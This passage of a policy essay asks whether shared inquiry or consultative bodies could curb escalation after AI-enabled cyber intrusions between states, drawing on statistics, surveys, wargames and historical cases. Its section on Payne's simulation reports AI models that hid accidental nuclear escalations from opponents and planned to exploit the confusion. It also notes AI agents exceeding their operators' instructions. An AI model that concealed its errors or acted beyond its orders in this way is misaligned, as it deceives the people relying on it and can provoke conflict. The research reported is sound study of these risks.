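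An institution that restrains only one side might be unattractive to that side. Jake Sullivan said that China sees American proposals to limit a capability as a trap, and Washington could see an AI incident body in much the same way. If Beijing expected the body to hold the United States back, it might also take more risks. No such body exists, so neither government has reacted in these ways, but the difference in accountability gives both a reason to consider these possibilities before they agree to one.

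Chiba and Fang suggest that other countries could use heavier penalties, such as sanctions, against less accountable governments. This would be difficult with China, which can veto Security Council action and could retaliate economically. They also suggest that the internet, which had 560 million users in China when they wrote, might be making the country's leaders more sensitive to public opinion. But a public that learns more about a foreign intrusion may demand a harsher response.

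The vetoes matter less for public criticism than for enforcement. Britain and France each had a veto in 1956 but could not stop the General Assembly from condemning them. A majority of states could take a position on an AI dispute in the same way, although the United States and China might persuade many to stay out of it.

Uncertain attribution may be less of an obstacle here than it is for a court. In a territorial dispute, everyone knows which state is threatening to take the land. An organisation cannot criticise an intruder it has not identified, but it can oppose retaliation, because governments usually impose sanctions or move forces openly. In most of the 90 cases, organisations asked both sides to stop, which did not require deciding who was at fault. A body could do the same while investigators were still examining an intrusion.

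The victim would then be the main state restrained, which might weaken the domestic effect. British voters in 1956 could see their government's attack on Egypt as a mistake, but voters whose hospitals had lost records to a foreign AI agent might trust their own government's account of the attack more than a distant organisation's call for patience.

Like other statistics on militarised disputes, Chiba and Fang's main comparison starts at the fifth rung of the escalation ladder, so we can learn little from it about sanctions or counter-intrusions. The definition of a militarised dispute that Russett and colleagues use also excludes acts that are accidental, covert or not authorised by a government, so it would not cover an AI agent that broke into a foreign network without orders.

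### Whether organisations only reflect power

Realists, who explain international politics mainly through the power and interests of states, object more generally that organisations usually rely entirely on powerful members for enforcement. If organisations act only when those members want them to, the members deserve the credit for any peace that follows, and a rival that resists the members will also resist the organisation.

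Russett and colleagues tried to meet this objection by including relative power and alliances in their model. They counted two states as allied if both had an alliance with the United States, in case American dominance explained the results. Pairs of states with more shared memberships still had fewer disputes. Shannon and colleagues found that memberships shortened disputes even during open conflict, where realists would expect organisations to matter least. They also found that memberships do not prevent disputes from starting, and they acknowledge that this supports the realists.

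Controls for power do not fully answer the objection, because they compare the strength of the two disputants and do not measure what a third state wanted. A realist could say that in the Suez Crisis, Britain gave way because of pressure from a third state, the United States, and the falling pound. Chiba and Fang give the United Nations a larger role. President Eisenhower had tried to settle the crisis before the fighting through two conferences in London, but British and French leaders still did not believe that he would oppose them. Taking the issue to the General Assembly convinced them. On this account, the United Nations made American power more effective by showing that Washington was serious.

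*Costs and Commitment* (2014), a dissertation on disputes in which states already had a severe conflict of interest, similarly concludes that the costs an organisation can impose on its members are crucial to whether it reduces the use of force. This makes the realist objection especially serious for the United States and China. Eisenhower could pressure Britain because it was weaker than the United States and depended on it. No third state has that kind of leverage over both the United States and China, and no organisation could easily impose costs that either would find unbearable.

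Such an institution is mostly left with work that does not require superior power, such as passing on warnings, establishing facts and informing the public. These studies provide little evidence about that work, apart from public criticism, because they count memberships and formal positions.

### Two decades of cyber disputes without a judge

The record of cyber conflict is the main evidence against the claim that shared institutions reduce escalation. States have accused each other of serious intrusions since at least the Titan Rain attacks of the early 2000s, and the main rivals have never had a shared institution to judge such cases. If the lack of one made escalation likely, some of these disputes should have led to military force by now.

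Cyber incidents have mostly not escalated into armed conflict. Lohn examines 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis collected. One is that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. Another is that adversaries routinely use their cyber capabilities but mostly stay below the level of armed conflict. Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue in their book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation.

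This record shows that states can manage cyber disputes for a long time without a court, but not that a court would make no difference. Researchers cannot use the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute data, which cover cyber operations between rival states, to compare rivals that share a court for such cases with rivals that do not, because no rivals share one. The record also provides more evidence about severe escalation than about lower-level escalation. Governments have publicly accused each other, seized domains and intruded into each other's networks in return, and a trusted inquiry might have prevented some of that.

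A long run without disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose there had been 400 serious intrusions in 20 years and none had led to military force. If each had carried a 0.75% risk of doing so, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none did. At that level of risk, the chance of at least one military crisis in a given year would be 14% with 20 intrusions a year and 53% with 100. The true risk is probably lower, but this record could not rule out 0.75%, and AI may well increase the number of intrusions.

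### Why states have held back, and whether AI changes it

Whether the restraint will last depends on what caused it. One explanation is that cyberattacks have usually done little permanent damage, and a government has less reason to risk a war over a network it can restore from a backup. Lohn reports that many scholars consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible, and that the attacks played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

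Stuxnet is a difficult case for this explanation because it destroyed centrifuges and Iran did not go to war over it. But it damaged only one programme and killed nobody, so the harm may still have been too small to provoke a military response. An attack that caused many deaths would be a stronger test.

AI could weaken this kind of restraint by making harmful attacks easier. Lohn points out that power, water, transport and other critical systems are hard to defend well because they are numerous, varied and complex. In the United States, state and local governments manage many of them. An attacker who can run many capable agents at once might find weak points in more of these systems. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and monitor their networks. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some parts of cyber defence and weaken others, and he sees no single answer to which side will gain overall.

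States may also hold back because most intrusions look like espionage, which they all practise. President Trump's dismissal of the Artex intrusions fits this explanation. Governments have long treated spying as an irritation rather than an attack, and they could continue to do so when AI does the spying, provided the victim can tell that the intruder only wanted information.

An AI agent might make intent harder to judge. An operator could send an agent to copy files and find that it had also disabled a security system in its way. The victim would see the damage but not the instructions. In the Hugging Face case, the operators' aims were a poor guide to what their agents did. An inquiry that could establish what the operator had asked for would be more useful in such a case than after ordinary spying, where the motive is usually clear.

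Doubt about who was responsible can also restrain a victim, as the models of attribution predict. But doubt does not fully explain restraint, because governments have held back even when they were confident who was responsible. The United States, for example, blamed Russia in 2016 but did not respond with force. If AI makes attribution harder, it may make victims more restrained but also encourage attackers.

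Healey and Jervis have suggested that cyber operations can act as a pressure release valve. A government that feels it must respond to an insult or a setback can do so with an intrusion, which is less risky than a missile strike. If they are right, an institution that made cyber operations more embarrassing or otherwise less attractive might lead such a government to choose something more dangerous. AI would give states more and cheaper ways to respond like this, but an agent that did more damage than its government intended could turn a limited reply into a new provocation.

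These explanations all depend on governments deciding how far to go. Lohn also considers criminals, terrorists, political activists and people who hack for fun. Terrorists have the least interest in restraint, but he notes that their cyberattacks have historically been unsophisticated. If AI supplied the missing skill, a terrorist group could do damage that a cautious government would have avoided. Some criminals live under the protection of a state that may direct or influence them, and others are state hackers earning money on the side. The victim of a severe attack by such a group would have to decide quickly whether to treat it as a crime or as an act of the state that sheltered the group, with little useful experience from the past two decades to draw on.

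## Survey experiments and crisis simulations

There have been few severe cyberattacks to study in the past two decades, so researchers also use fictional ones. In a survey experiment, each person reads a randomly chosen version of a fictional attack and says how the government should respond. In a crisis simulation, people or AI models play the governments and react to each other's moves. Both methods largely avoid selection effects, because the researcher decides which features each crisis has.

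### Doubt about the culprit

The public seems to tolerate cyberattacks better than other attacks. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) cite a 2019 survey study by Kreps and Schneider that found less support for retaliating against a cyber operation than against a physical attack with the same effects. Slides by Schneider, published by the research company NSI (2018), describe a similar experiment that asked Americans about an attack on a US power plant. Its nine scenarios combined cyber, conventional or nuclear means with different effects, including economic damage and deaths.

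Hedgecock and Sukin suspected that people were reacting to secrecy rather than to computers. In their experiment, they varied the type of attack, its effects, how certain the attribution was and when it came. The certainty and timing of attribution, which they treat as measures of how covert an attack is, had the most influence on support for retaliation. Support was high whether the attack did a lot of damage or a little. If they are right, an inquiry could affect public opinion by changing both how certain the attribution is and how long it takes.

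Survey results differ on how much the damage from an attack affects support for retaliation. Kreps and Das (2017) found that American casualties sharply increased support for retaliating against a cyberattack. If deaths made people ignore doubts about who was responsible, an inquiry would have the least influence after the deadliest attacks.

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked how certain the public needs to be before it will support an economic, diplomatic or military response. Among their 2,025 US respondents, support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, as it does for the calculating victim in the retaliation models. Doubt reduced support more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. Respondents' party loyalties also mattered. When the evidence was ambiguous, people relied on what they already thought of the suspected country.

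An inquiry that reported real doubt about China's role in an AI incident might calm Americans less than the same report about France. That would weaken the claim that shared institutions reduce escalation, because rivals are the states most likely to need them.

Uncertainty can also frighten people. Shandler said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that cyberattacks terrify people, who don't fully understand them or know who is behind them. A clear finding could reduce that fear but also give people someone to retaliate against.

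### Findings from outside government

An inquiry would also change who makes the accusation. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (2022) tests a similar change in two survey experiments on how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack. The experiments varied whether partisan figures, intelligence agencies or independent experts outside government endorsed the claims. Democrats and Republicans both responded much more favourably to the independent experts than to the intelligence agencies.

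Respondents who accepted an accusation did not always want to act on it. In a test that linked blame to punishment, Democrats seemed to answer strategically rather than endorse a proposal by Donald Trump, then in his first term as president.

These results suggest that an outside body could persuade a sceptical public, but they don't show that it would calm people. Jardine and colleagues found more support for retaliation when attribution was more certain. Retaliation might therefore be more popular if independent experts blamed a rival than if intelligence agencies did. An inquiry is more likely to restrain the public by clearing a suspect or by finding that an AI agent acted without orders. The experiments in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* tested reactions to accusations, not to findings of this kind.

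The experts in that study also had no tie to a foreign government. Americans might trust a joint US-Chinese body less, because some of its members would have been approved by Beijing. Kydd's model gives a reason to expect this, since a state is more likely to believe a mediator who shares some of its aims.

Outsiders may judge the evidence more calmly than the victim does. *Can you have it both ways?* proposes that anger explains why the target of an unclaimed attack often feels sure who did it when third parties with the same information do not. On this account, anger makes people feel certain, want someone to blame and process information less carefully. An experiment with a fictional terrorist attack gave this explanation some support. A victim's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to the strength of its evidence, which is a good argument for an outside inquiry. But anger could also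 lead the victim's public to reject a cautious report.

### When a denial helps

A public finding could take away the deniability that helps governments hold back. *Denying the Obvious* reports three survey experiments on attacks that are officially secret but publicly known. American respondents read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships in the Persian Gulf. All of them saw evidence that the country was responsible, but some read that it had claimed responsibility and others that it had denied it. The denial made respondents less inclined to escalate. The first experiment had 954 participants, according to the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*.

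The researchers tested three possible reasons for the effect. A denial might make it easier to back down without losing face, be less insulting than an open claim, or leave some doubt about who was responsible.

Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect of denials. Political Violence at Glance's *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* describes their May 2022 experiment, in which 854 US residents read about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. All of them read that intelligence agencies and independent analysts had identified Russia as the likely culprit. The two studies used different attackers and targets, and Pischedda and Cheon ran theirs during a real war, so denials may help only in some circumstances.

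If China's denials of AI-enabled intrusions make it easier for the United States to show restraint, that is another reason for an inquiry to report confidentially to both governments.

### Games with human players

People who play a government in a simulated cyber crisis are often cautious. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which players representing Beijing preferred to "wait and see", gathering more intelligence and lobbying diplomatically instead of launching offensive cyber operations. A survey experiment with 800 respondents from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, gave similar results. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred an escalatory offensive response.

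Players who look for information and diplomacy might well use a shared body that offered both. Their restraint also suggests that many crises would not escalate even without one.

Some survey evidence fits the suggestion that cyber operations can work as a pressure release valve. *Deescalation pathways and disruptive technology* describes survey experiments in which respondents could choose from many responses to a military crisis. When they chose a cyber response, it was more often than not to de-escalate. But Schneider's slides, which NSI published, report no evidence from wargames that cyber operations are effective signals, partly because it is difficult to link an action to its effect. A government might intend a counter-intrusion as a mild reply, while its rival might see it as a new attack. A consultation could clear up the misunderstanding if the governments were willing to discuss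 operations they normally keep secret.

A larger game suggests that too much confidence can be more dangerous than doubt. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran it with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a state that was disputing territory with a comparable nuclear rival, in one mild crisis and one more serious one. The researchers gave teams one of four briefings at random:

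- the team could hack the rival's nuclear command system, and its own system was also vulnerable
- the team could hack the rival's system, and its own was safe
- the team's own system was vulnerable, and it could not hack the rival's
- neither system had a known weakness

The researchers found no sign that vulnerable teams rushed to use nuclear weapons before they lost control of them. Vulnerability did encourage teams to let lower-level commanders or automated systems launch the weapons, which would protect a state's ability to respond but make an accidental launch more likely. The ability to hack the rival was more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident and encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces and put their own on alert.

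The teams knew which state they faced, so the game tested doubts about technology, not about who was to blame. It still suggests two risks for a fact-finding body. A report that overstates the certainty of its evidence might do more harm than one that admits doubt. Investigators who examined a government's networks closely enough to trace an intrusion could also learn how to break into them, and if the rival obtained that information, it would be in the same position as the most dangerous teams.

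### AI players and hidden accidents

The simulation most relevant to notification had no human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides' actions took effect at the same time.

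Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose any action at or above the level of announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15% when the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high, respectively. The affected model was told that the escalation was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

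Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. The affected models had prompts to consider telling their opponents, but none said that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion. In one game, Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made its opponent think it "more risk-prone than I actually am", and that it would use this impression to secure its territorial gains.

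Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 said its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. In one, it chose nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the program turned them into an attack on the opponent's capital and population centres.

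In Payne's simulation, the models could explain their accidents but never did. A government could be in a similar position if its AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders. It might know that the intrusion was an accident, but the victim would not. An alert line between them would help only if the government used it, so the simulation gives some reason to require notification instead of leaving it to each government.

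A duty to notify might not be enough, because a state that ordered an intrusion could also claim that its system had malfunctioned. Suppose that 30% of serious intrusions are accidents and that every state reports its own accidents. If half of the states that ordered an intrusion also claim an accident, only 46% of accident claims are true. If investigators can expose enough false claims that only one in ten of those states makes one, the share rises to 81%. Notification would then work better with fact-finding than alone. In Payne's simulation, a model had no way to prove that an escalation was an accident, which may be one reason none tried.

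The models' suspicion is harder to interpret. Payne's instructions told the leader of one state that its opponent was unpredictable and prone to "dramatic escalation". The program also recorded occasions when a nuclear-level action went far beyond the announced intention, and labelled them "significant past deceptions". Under the rules Payne describes, a large accident could have been recorded this way. A model that then treated the accident as a deception was partly following its briefing.

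Suspicion was also often reasonable, because Claude went beyond its announced intention in 60% of its most aggressive actions. If accidents affect 10% of a state's actions and the state deliberately exceeds its announcements 60% of the time, an accident is involved in only about 16% of the cases where it goes further than announced. If it deliberately exceeds them just 10% of the time, the share is about 53%. Notification may therefore be most useful between governments that usually do what they say.

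But a reputation for keeping one's word did not guarantee restraint. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides had high credibility, yet the game escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2, also with high credibility, played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each model played itself only once, but the results suggest that believable messages help less when they are threats.

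GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. An inquiry needs time, so it may be least useful when a government thinks it will lose the chance to respond if it waits. Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, and some of the scenarios with deadlines also threatened a state's survival.

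### Testing a fact-finding body

Surveys and games have different weaknesses, so a finding is more convincing when both support it. The surveys measure what members of the public would support, and all the samples described here were American. Public opinion can encourage or restrain a government, but it does not determine what the government does. Schneider and colleagues point out that games come closer to real decisions because teams discuss a detailed crisis for hours. Still, the players lose nothing if they start a war. This might make some of them reckless, while others might be careful because researchers are watching.

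AI models are the weakest substitute for a government. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's own tournament, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although real governments sometimes back down. The frequency of nuclear war in his games is therefore weak evidence about the real risk. His method is more useful for testing whether a change in the rules changes what the models do.

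None of the surveys and games described here compared play with and without a fact-finding body. In a suitable experiment, two teams of five people could play rival governments. In the scenario, an AI agent on one state's servers has shut down hospitals in the other. The accused team learns privately whether it ordered the attack, its own agent acted without orders, or a third party was responsible. The victim team sees technical evidence that is clear in half of the games and ambiguous in the rest.

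Half of the games in each group would also have a panel that both teams had helped choose. The panel could examine the agent's logs and would report after a fixed time. Researchers would record how far the victim escalated and whether it retaliated against a state that had given no order. They would also record how often a guilty state faced no response.

Researchers could compare games with and without the panel to see whether it reduces escalation. They could then check whether it makes more difference when the evidence is ambiguous.

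Getting the second answer would take many more players. If victims retaliated in 40% of games without the panel and 20% of games with it, researchers would need about 160 games, or 1,600 players, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is almost three times as many players as in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Detecting a 20-point gap between the panel's effect in clear cases and its effect in ambiguous ones would take about four times as many games.

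Governments choose whether to accept real institutions, an important feature that random assignment would remove. In some games, teams could instead vote on whether to have a panel before learning which side they would play. If the more cautious teams voted for a panel more often, researchers could measure the selection effect that makes real organisations difficult to study.

Researchers could test variations of the rules cheaply on AI models before involving people. They could add to Payne's simulation an inspector who can confirm that an escalation was an accident. In some games the models could choose whether to call the inspector, and in others they would have to report accidents and would lose territory if the inspector caught them hiding one. If models disclosed accidents once they could prove them, the lack of proof would probably explain much of their silence in the original games.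 If they disclosed accidents only under threat of a penalty, that would suggest they kept quiet because ambiguity was useful.

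## What inquiries and consultative bodies did in past crises

In experiments, researchers decide which rivals get a panel, but Britain and Russia had to decide for themselves after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea in October 1904. That dispute and five later cases give some idea of how real governments act with or without a shared institution. For each case, this section considers what the states disputed, what evidence a body could obtain, what it found, how the governments responded, and what else might explain the outcome.

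### The Dogger Bank inquiry

Russia was at war with Japan, and one of its squadrons was crossing the North Sea on its way to the Far East. Its commander, Admiral Rozhdestvensky, had been warned that torpedo boats might attack. On the evening of 21 October, a Russian transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble fired on a Swedish ship and other vessels, then telegraphed him that it was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats". At about one the next morning, near the Dogger Bank, the flagship's lookouts saw a green rocket and an unlit vessel that seemed to be heading for them. The rocket was a routine signal from a British trawler fleet. The squadron fired for ten to twelve minutes, killed two fishermen, injured six and sank a trawler. It also hit one of its own cruisers, the Aurora.

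France suggested an international inquiry, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and the two governments signed its terms about five weeks after the shooting. The *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904) called for Britain, Russia, France and the United States to each supply a senior naval officer, and for those four to choose a fifth commissioner. The five would decide by majority vote who was responsible and how much blame they deserved, which goes beyond fact-finding in the strict sense. They could not demand evidence, since each government promised to supply it only "to the utmost extent which they may find possible".

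Choate (1905), the American ambassador in London, forwarded the commissioners' findings to Washington in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. The majority concluded that there had been no torpedo boats, that the firing was unjustified and that Rozhdestvensky was responsible. The Russian commissioner disagreed, insisting that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. The commissioners could not establish exactly what the Russian gunners had been aiming at, though they thought the flagship might have mistaken the Aurora for an enemy. They learned that another Russian admiral had passed the same fishing fleet earlier that night, lit up the nearest boats with his searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

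The commissioners ended their report by saying that their findings did not discredit Admiral Rozhdestvensky's military qualities or his humanity. The report also found the British fishermen innocent, and Russia paid £66,000 in compensation. The Russian commissioner's dissent did little harm, perhaps because the majority had to include officers from countries outside the dispute.

The findings cannot explain why Britain and Russia did not fight in the autumn of 1904, because the commissioners did not report until 26 February 1905. Agreeing to hold an inquiry may have helped, since it gave both governments a reason to wait. But they had other reasons to avoid a war, and Russia was already fighting one. *The Dogger Bank Atrocity* (Manawatu Herald, November 1904) relayed a cable from The Times' correspondents in Russia, who reported a general belief there that England would accept any solution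 to avert war, and a growing belief among naval men that the squadron had fired on its own ships. The inquiry probably gave both governments a dignified way to avoid a war they already did not want. Even so, the British government would have found it hard to write that last paragraph itself.

### Two navies that met every year

American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other at sea for much of the Cold War. The United States proposed talks about this in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiators then needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes their speed to naval staffs, who conducted the talks, kept to practical matters and avoided political attention.

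The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, provided for three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, reports of incidents through the naval attachés in each capital, and an annual review. In a 1973 protocol, as FAS notes, each side also promised not to stage mock attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. The agreement created no investigators, so the navies had to rely on their own records of what had happened, although a captain harassed by a foreign warship usually knew which country it belonged to.

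The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement came under strain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts eight incidents in April 1980 involving the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow the next month. A legal adviser objected that the Soviet Union could call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the review existed to deal with complaints about such incidents. The Americans attended but declined the lavish entertainment that usually accompanied the talks, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

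In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. This is some of the best evidence that consultation can reduce low-level hostile acts, because officers on both sides changed their behavior. But Lehman was judging his own navy's agreement, and Winkler gives no count of incidents before and after it. Neither navy wanted to lose a ship in a collision, so some of the improvement might have happened without consultation.

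Dangerous flying still occurred. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes by the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The U.S. and Russian navies nevertheless continued to meet. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a meeting in May 2021, after the pandemic had prevented the previous year's.

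### Private talks and a radar in Siberia

Also in 1972, the two governments created a Standing Consultative Commission under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Each side sent a commissioner and advisers to Geneva to discuss whether the other was keeping its promises. The commission had no inspectors, and nobody had the power to rule on disputes. Each government watched the other with satellites and other remote sensors, and both had promised not to interfere with these sensors or deliberately evade them.

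Two American commissioners described the commission's work to senators in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The United States had raised eight issues, including whether the Soviet Union had tested an air-defence radar as part of a missile defence. Sidney Graybeal, the former commissioner, thought the Soviet Union also had a legitimate complaint about the shelters the Americans had put over their missile silos. He said the two sides had been able to discuss the radar without the United States revealing how it knew about it.

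Both men gave much of the credit to a rule that neither side could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners consented. Graybeal said the rule let them clear up an ambiguous activity before outsiders concluded that someone had broken the treaty. He also warned against waiting too long to raise a question, since delay breeds suspicion. Both men had an interest in praising the commission, because the Senate was considering a second arms treaty that would give the commission more to do. But *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) gives a similar account, in which most American complaints in the early years concerned ambiguous parts of the treaty and the two governments dealt with them by agreeing on what disputed phrases meant.

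The commission had less success with a clear violation. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Americans raised the radar in the commission in 1983. Soviet officials replied that it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own new radars in Greenland and England (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). Stefanovich (2020) thinks those counter-charges deserve more attention than they usually get.

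The Reagan administration was losing patience with the commission by 1985. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and added, "The problem is violations," according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Accusing the Soviet Union of a violation also helped the administration answer critics of its own recently announced missile defence plan, which the treaty did not allow.

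Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right. In an internal note from December 1986, now available from George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inwards. The Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987. They confirmed that the radar was in the wrong place and doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites, but largely agreed that it could not guide a missile defence.

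Over lunch in August 1988, the senior Soviet arms control official, Viktor Karpov, admitted to his American counterpart that the radar's location was wrong. He offered to fit barriers that would narrow its beam, and later suggested running it jointly as a space-tracking station. He also asked that, if his government gave way, the Americans not "rub its nose in it". The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces these exchanges. The American delegation's instructions, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, were to document its position without negotiating, and the delegation insisted on demolition. The talks ended without agreement. In September 1989, President Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar.

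Soviet officials had conceded the main fact among themselves almost three years before that. By 1989, however, holding out put at risk a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. American officials had warned that the Senate might not approve START, a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar stood. Podvig and Woolf credit the commission with helping both sides understand precisely what they were arguing about, but they give more weight to both governments' wish to save their wider arms control relationship.

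In 2007 Russia fitted several warheads to a missile that START allowed to carry only one, and declared it a new type. The United States chose not to object, and a consultative commission agreed that Russia would mark the "new" missile's container by attaching a red box. Because both governments were willing to settle the matter, the commissioners could find a technical solution to what might have been a serious violation.

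The other dispute ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. From 2013 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile whose range broke the treaty, and Russia denied everything. The treaty's own commission did not formally discuss the technical details until late 2016, and the United States did not name the missile until late 2017. Secrecy had helped the earlier commissioners to talk, but here the United States never gave Russia its main evidence, and the two sides never agreed on the facts. By the time the treaty ended, neither government was very keen to save it, so full disclosure might not have rescued it.

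### Naming the culprit in Syria

During Syria's civil war, states disputed who had used chemical weapons. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with American and Russian support, authorised a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. The UN ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning them.

The investigators depended on the Council to renew their mandate. On 24 October 2017 Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed a renewal. *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that Russia left open the possibility of changing its position after seeing the investigators' results. The investigators then blamed the Syrian government for a sarin nerve agent attack, and Russia vetoed two more drafts in November. The first November veto was the tenth time in six years that Russia had moved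 to block Council action on Syria, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*.

The last draft would have extended the investigation by only 30 days, and twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it. Russia's ambassador said he could support no extension until the Council corrected fundamental flaws in the investigation. The American ambassador accused Russia of shielding an ally. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) records both statements. The American ambassador's explanation seems closer to the truth because Russia had tied its position to the results, though a government can also honestly doubt an investigator's methods.

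In June 2018 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used the OPCW's conference, where no state has a veto, to set up an Investigation and Identification Team. According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, convict anyone or declare that a state has broken the treaty. It names those responsible when it has "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than the International Court of Justice has applied in grave cases.

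That report came out more than nine years after the event it covered, a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and examined the remains of a gas cylinder that the OPCW had kept in its custody since April 2017. They also used chemical traces, such as chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, to assess whether someone could have staged the scene. They concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder.

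Assad's government never accepted the team's conclusions. When the team found in 2021 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on another town, Syria called the charge "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). The team has attributed six attacks to Assad's forces, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group. It blamed another on the Islamic State group, so it did not accuse only one side.

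Neither body seems to have affected the most dangerous escalation of the dispute. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) notes that the United States launched airstrikes after attacks in April 2017 and April 2018. The joint investigators were at work in 2017, but the United States did not wait for them, and it struck again in 2018, when they were no longer operating. The OPCW team investigated the 2018 attack from January 2021 to December 2022, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, and blamed Syria almost five years after the American strikes.

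After Assad fled in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let the team into the country and gave it documents, though its powers had not changed. In May 2026 OPCW inspectors found weapons that Assad had never declared, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria has since destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. Russia was still unpersuaded, and its delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*.

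The Syrian findings may still help courts convict people, but they failed to calm the dispute between governments because the accused state and its most powerful ally rejected them regardless of the evidence.

### Two American bargains with China

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan without permission, and China detained the plane's crew of 24. Each government said the other's pilot had caused the collision.

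No neutral body investigated the April 2001 collision between a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet near Hainan. The two countries' defence ministries had agreed in January 1998 to consult on military safety at sea, but diplomats settled the crisis. After eleven days the US ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for the US plane's landing without verbal clearance. The United States accepted no blame for the collision. China treated the letter as an apology and released the US crew, while the United States insisted that it had not apologised. China returned the aircraft, disassembled, that July.

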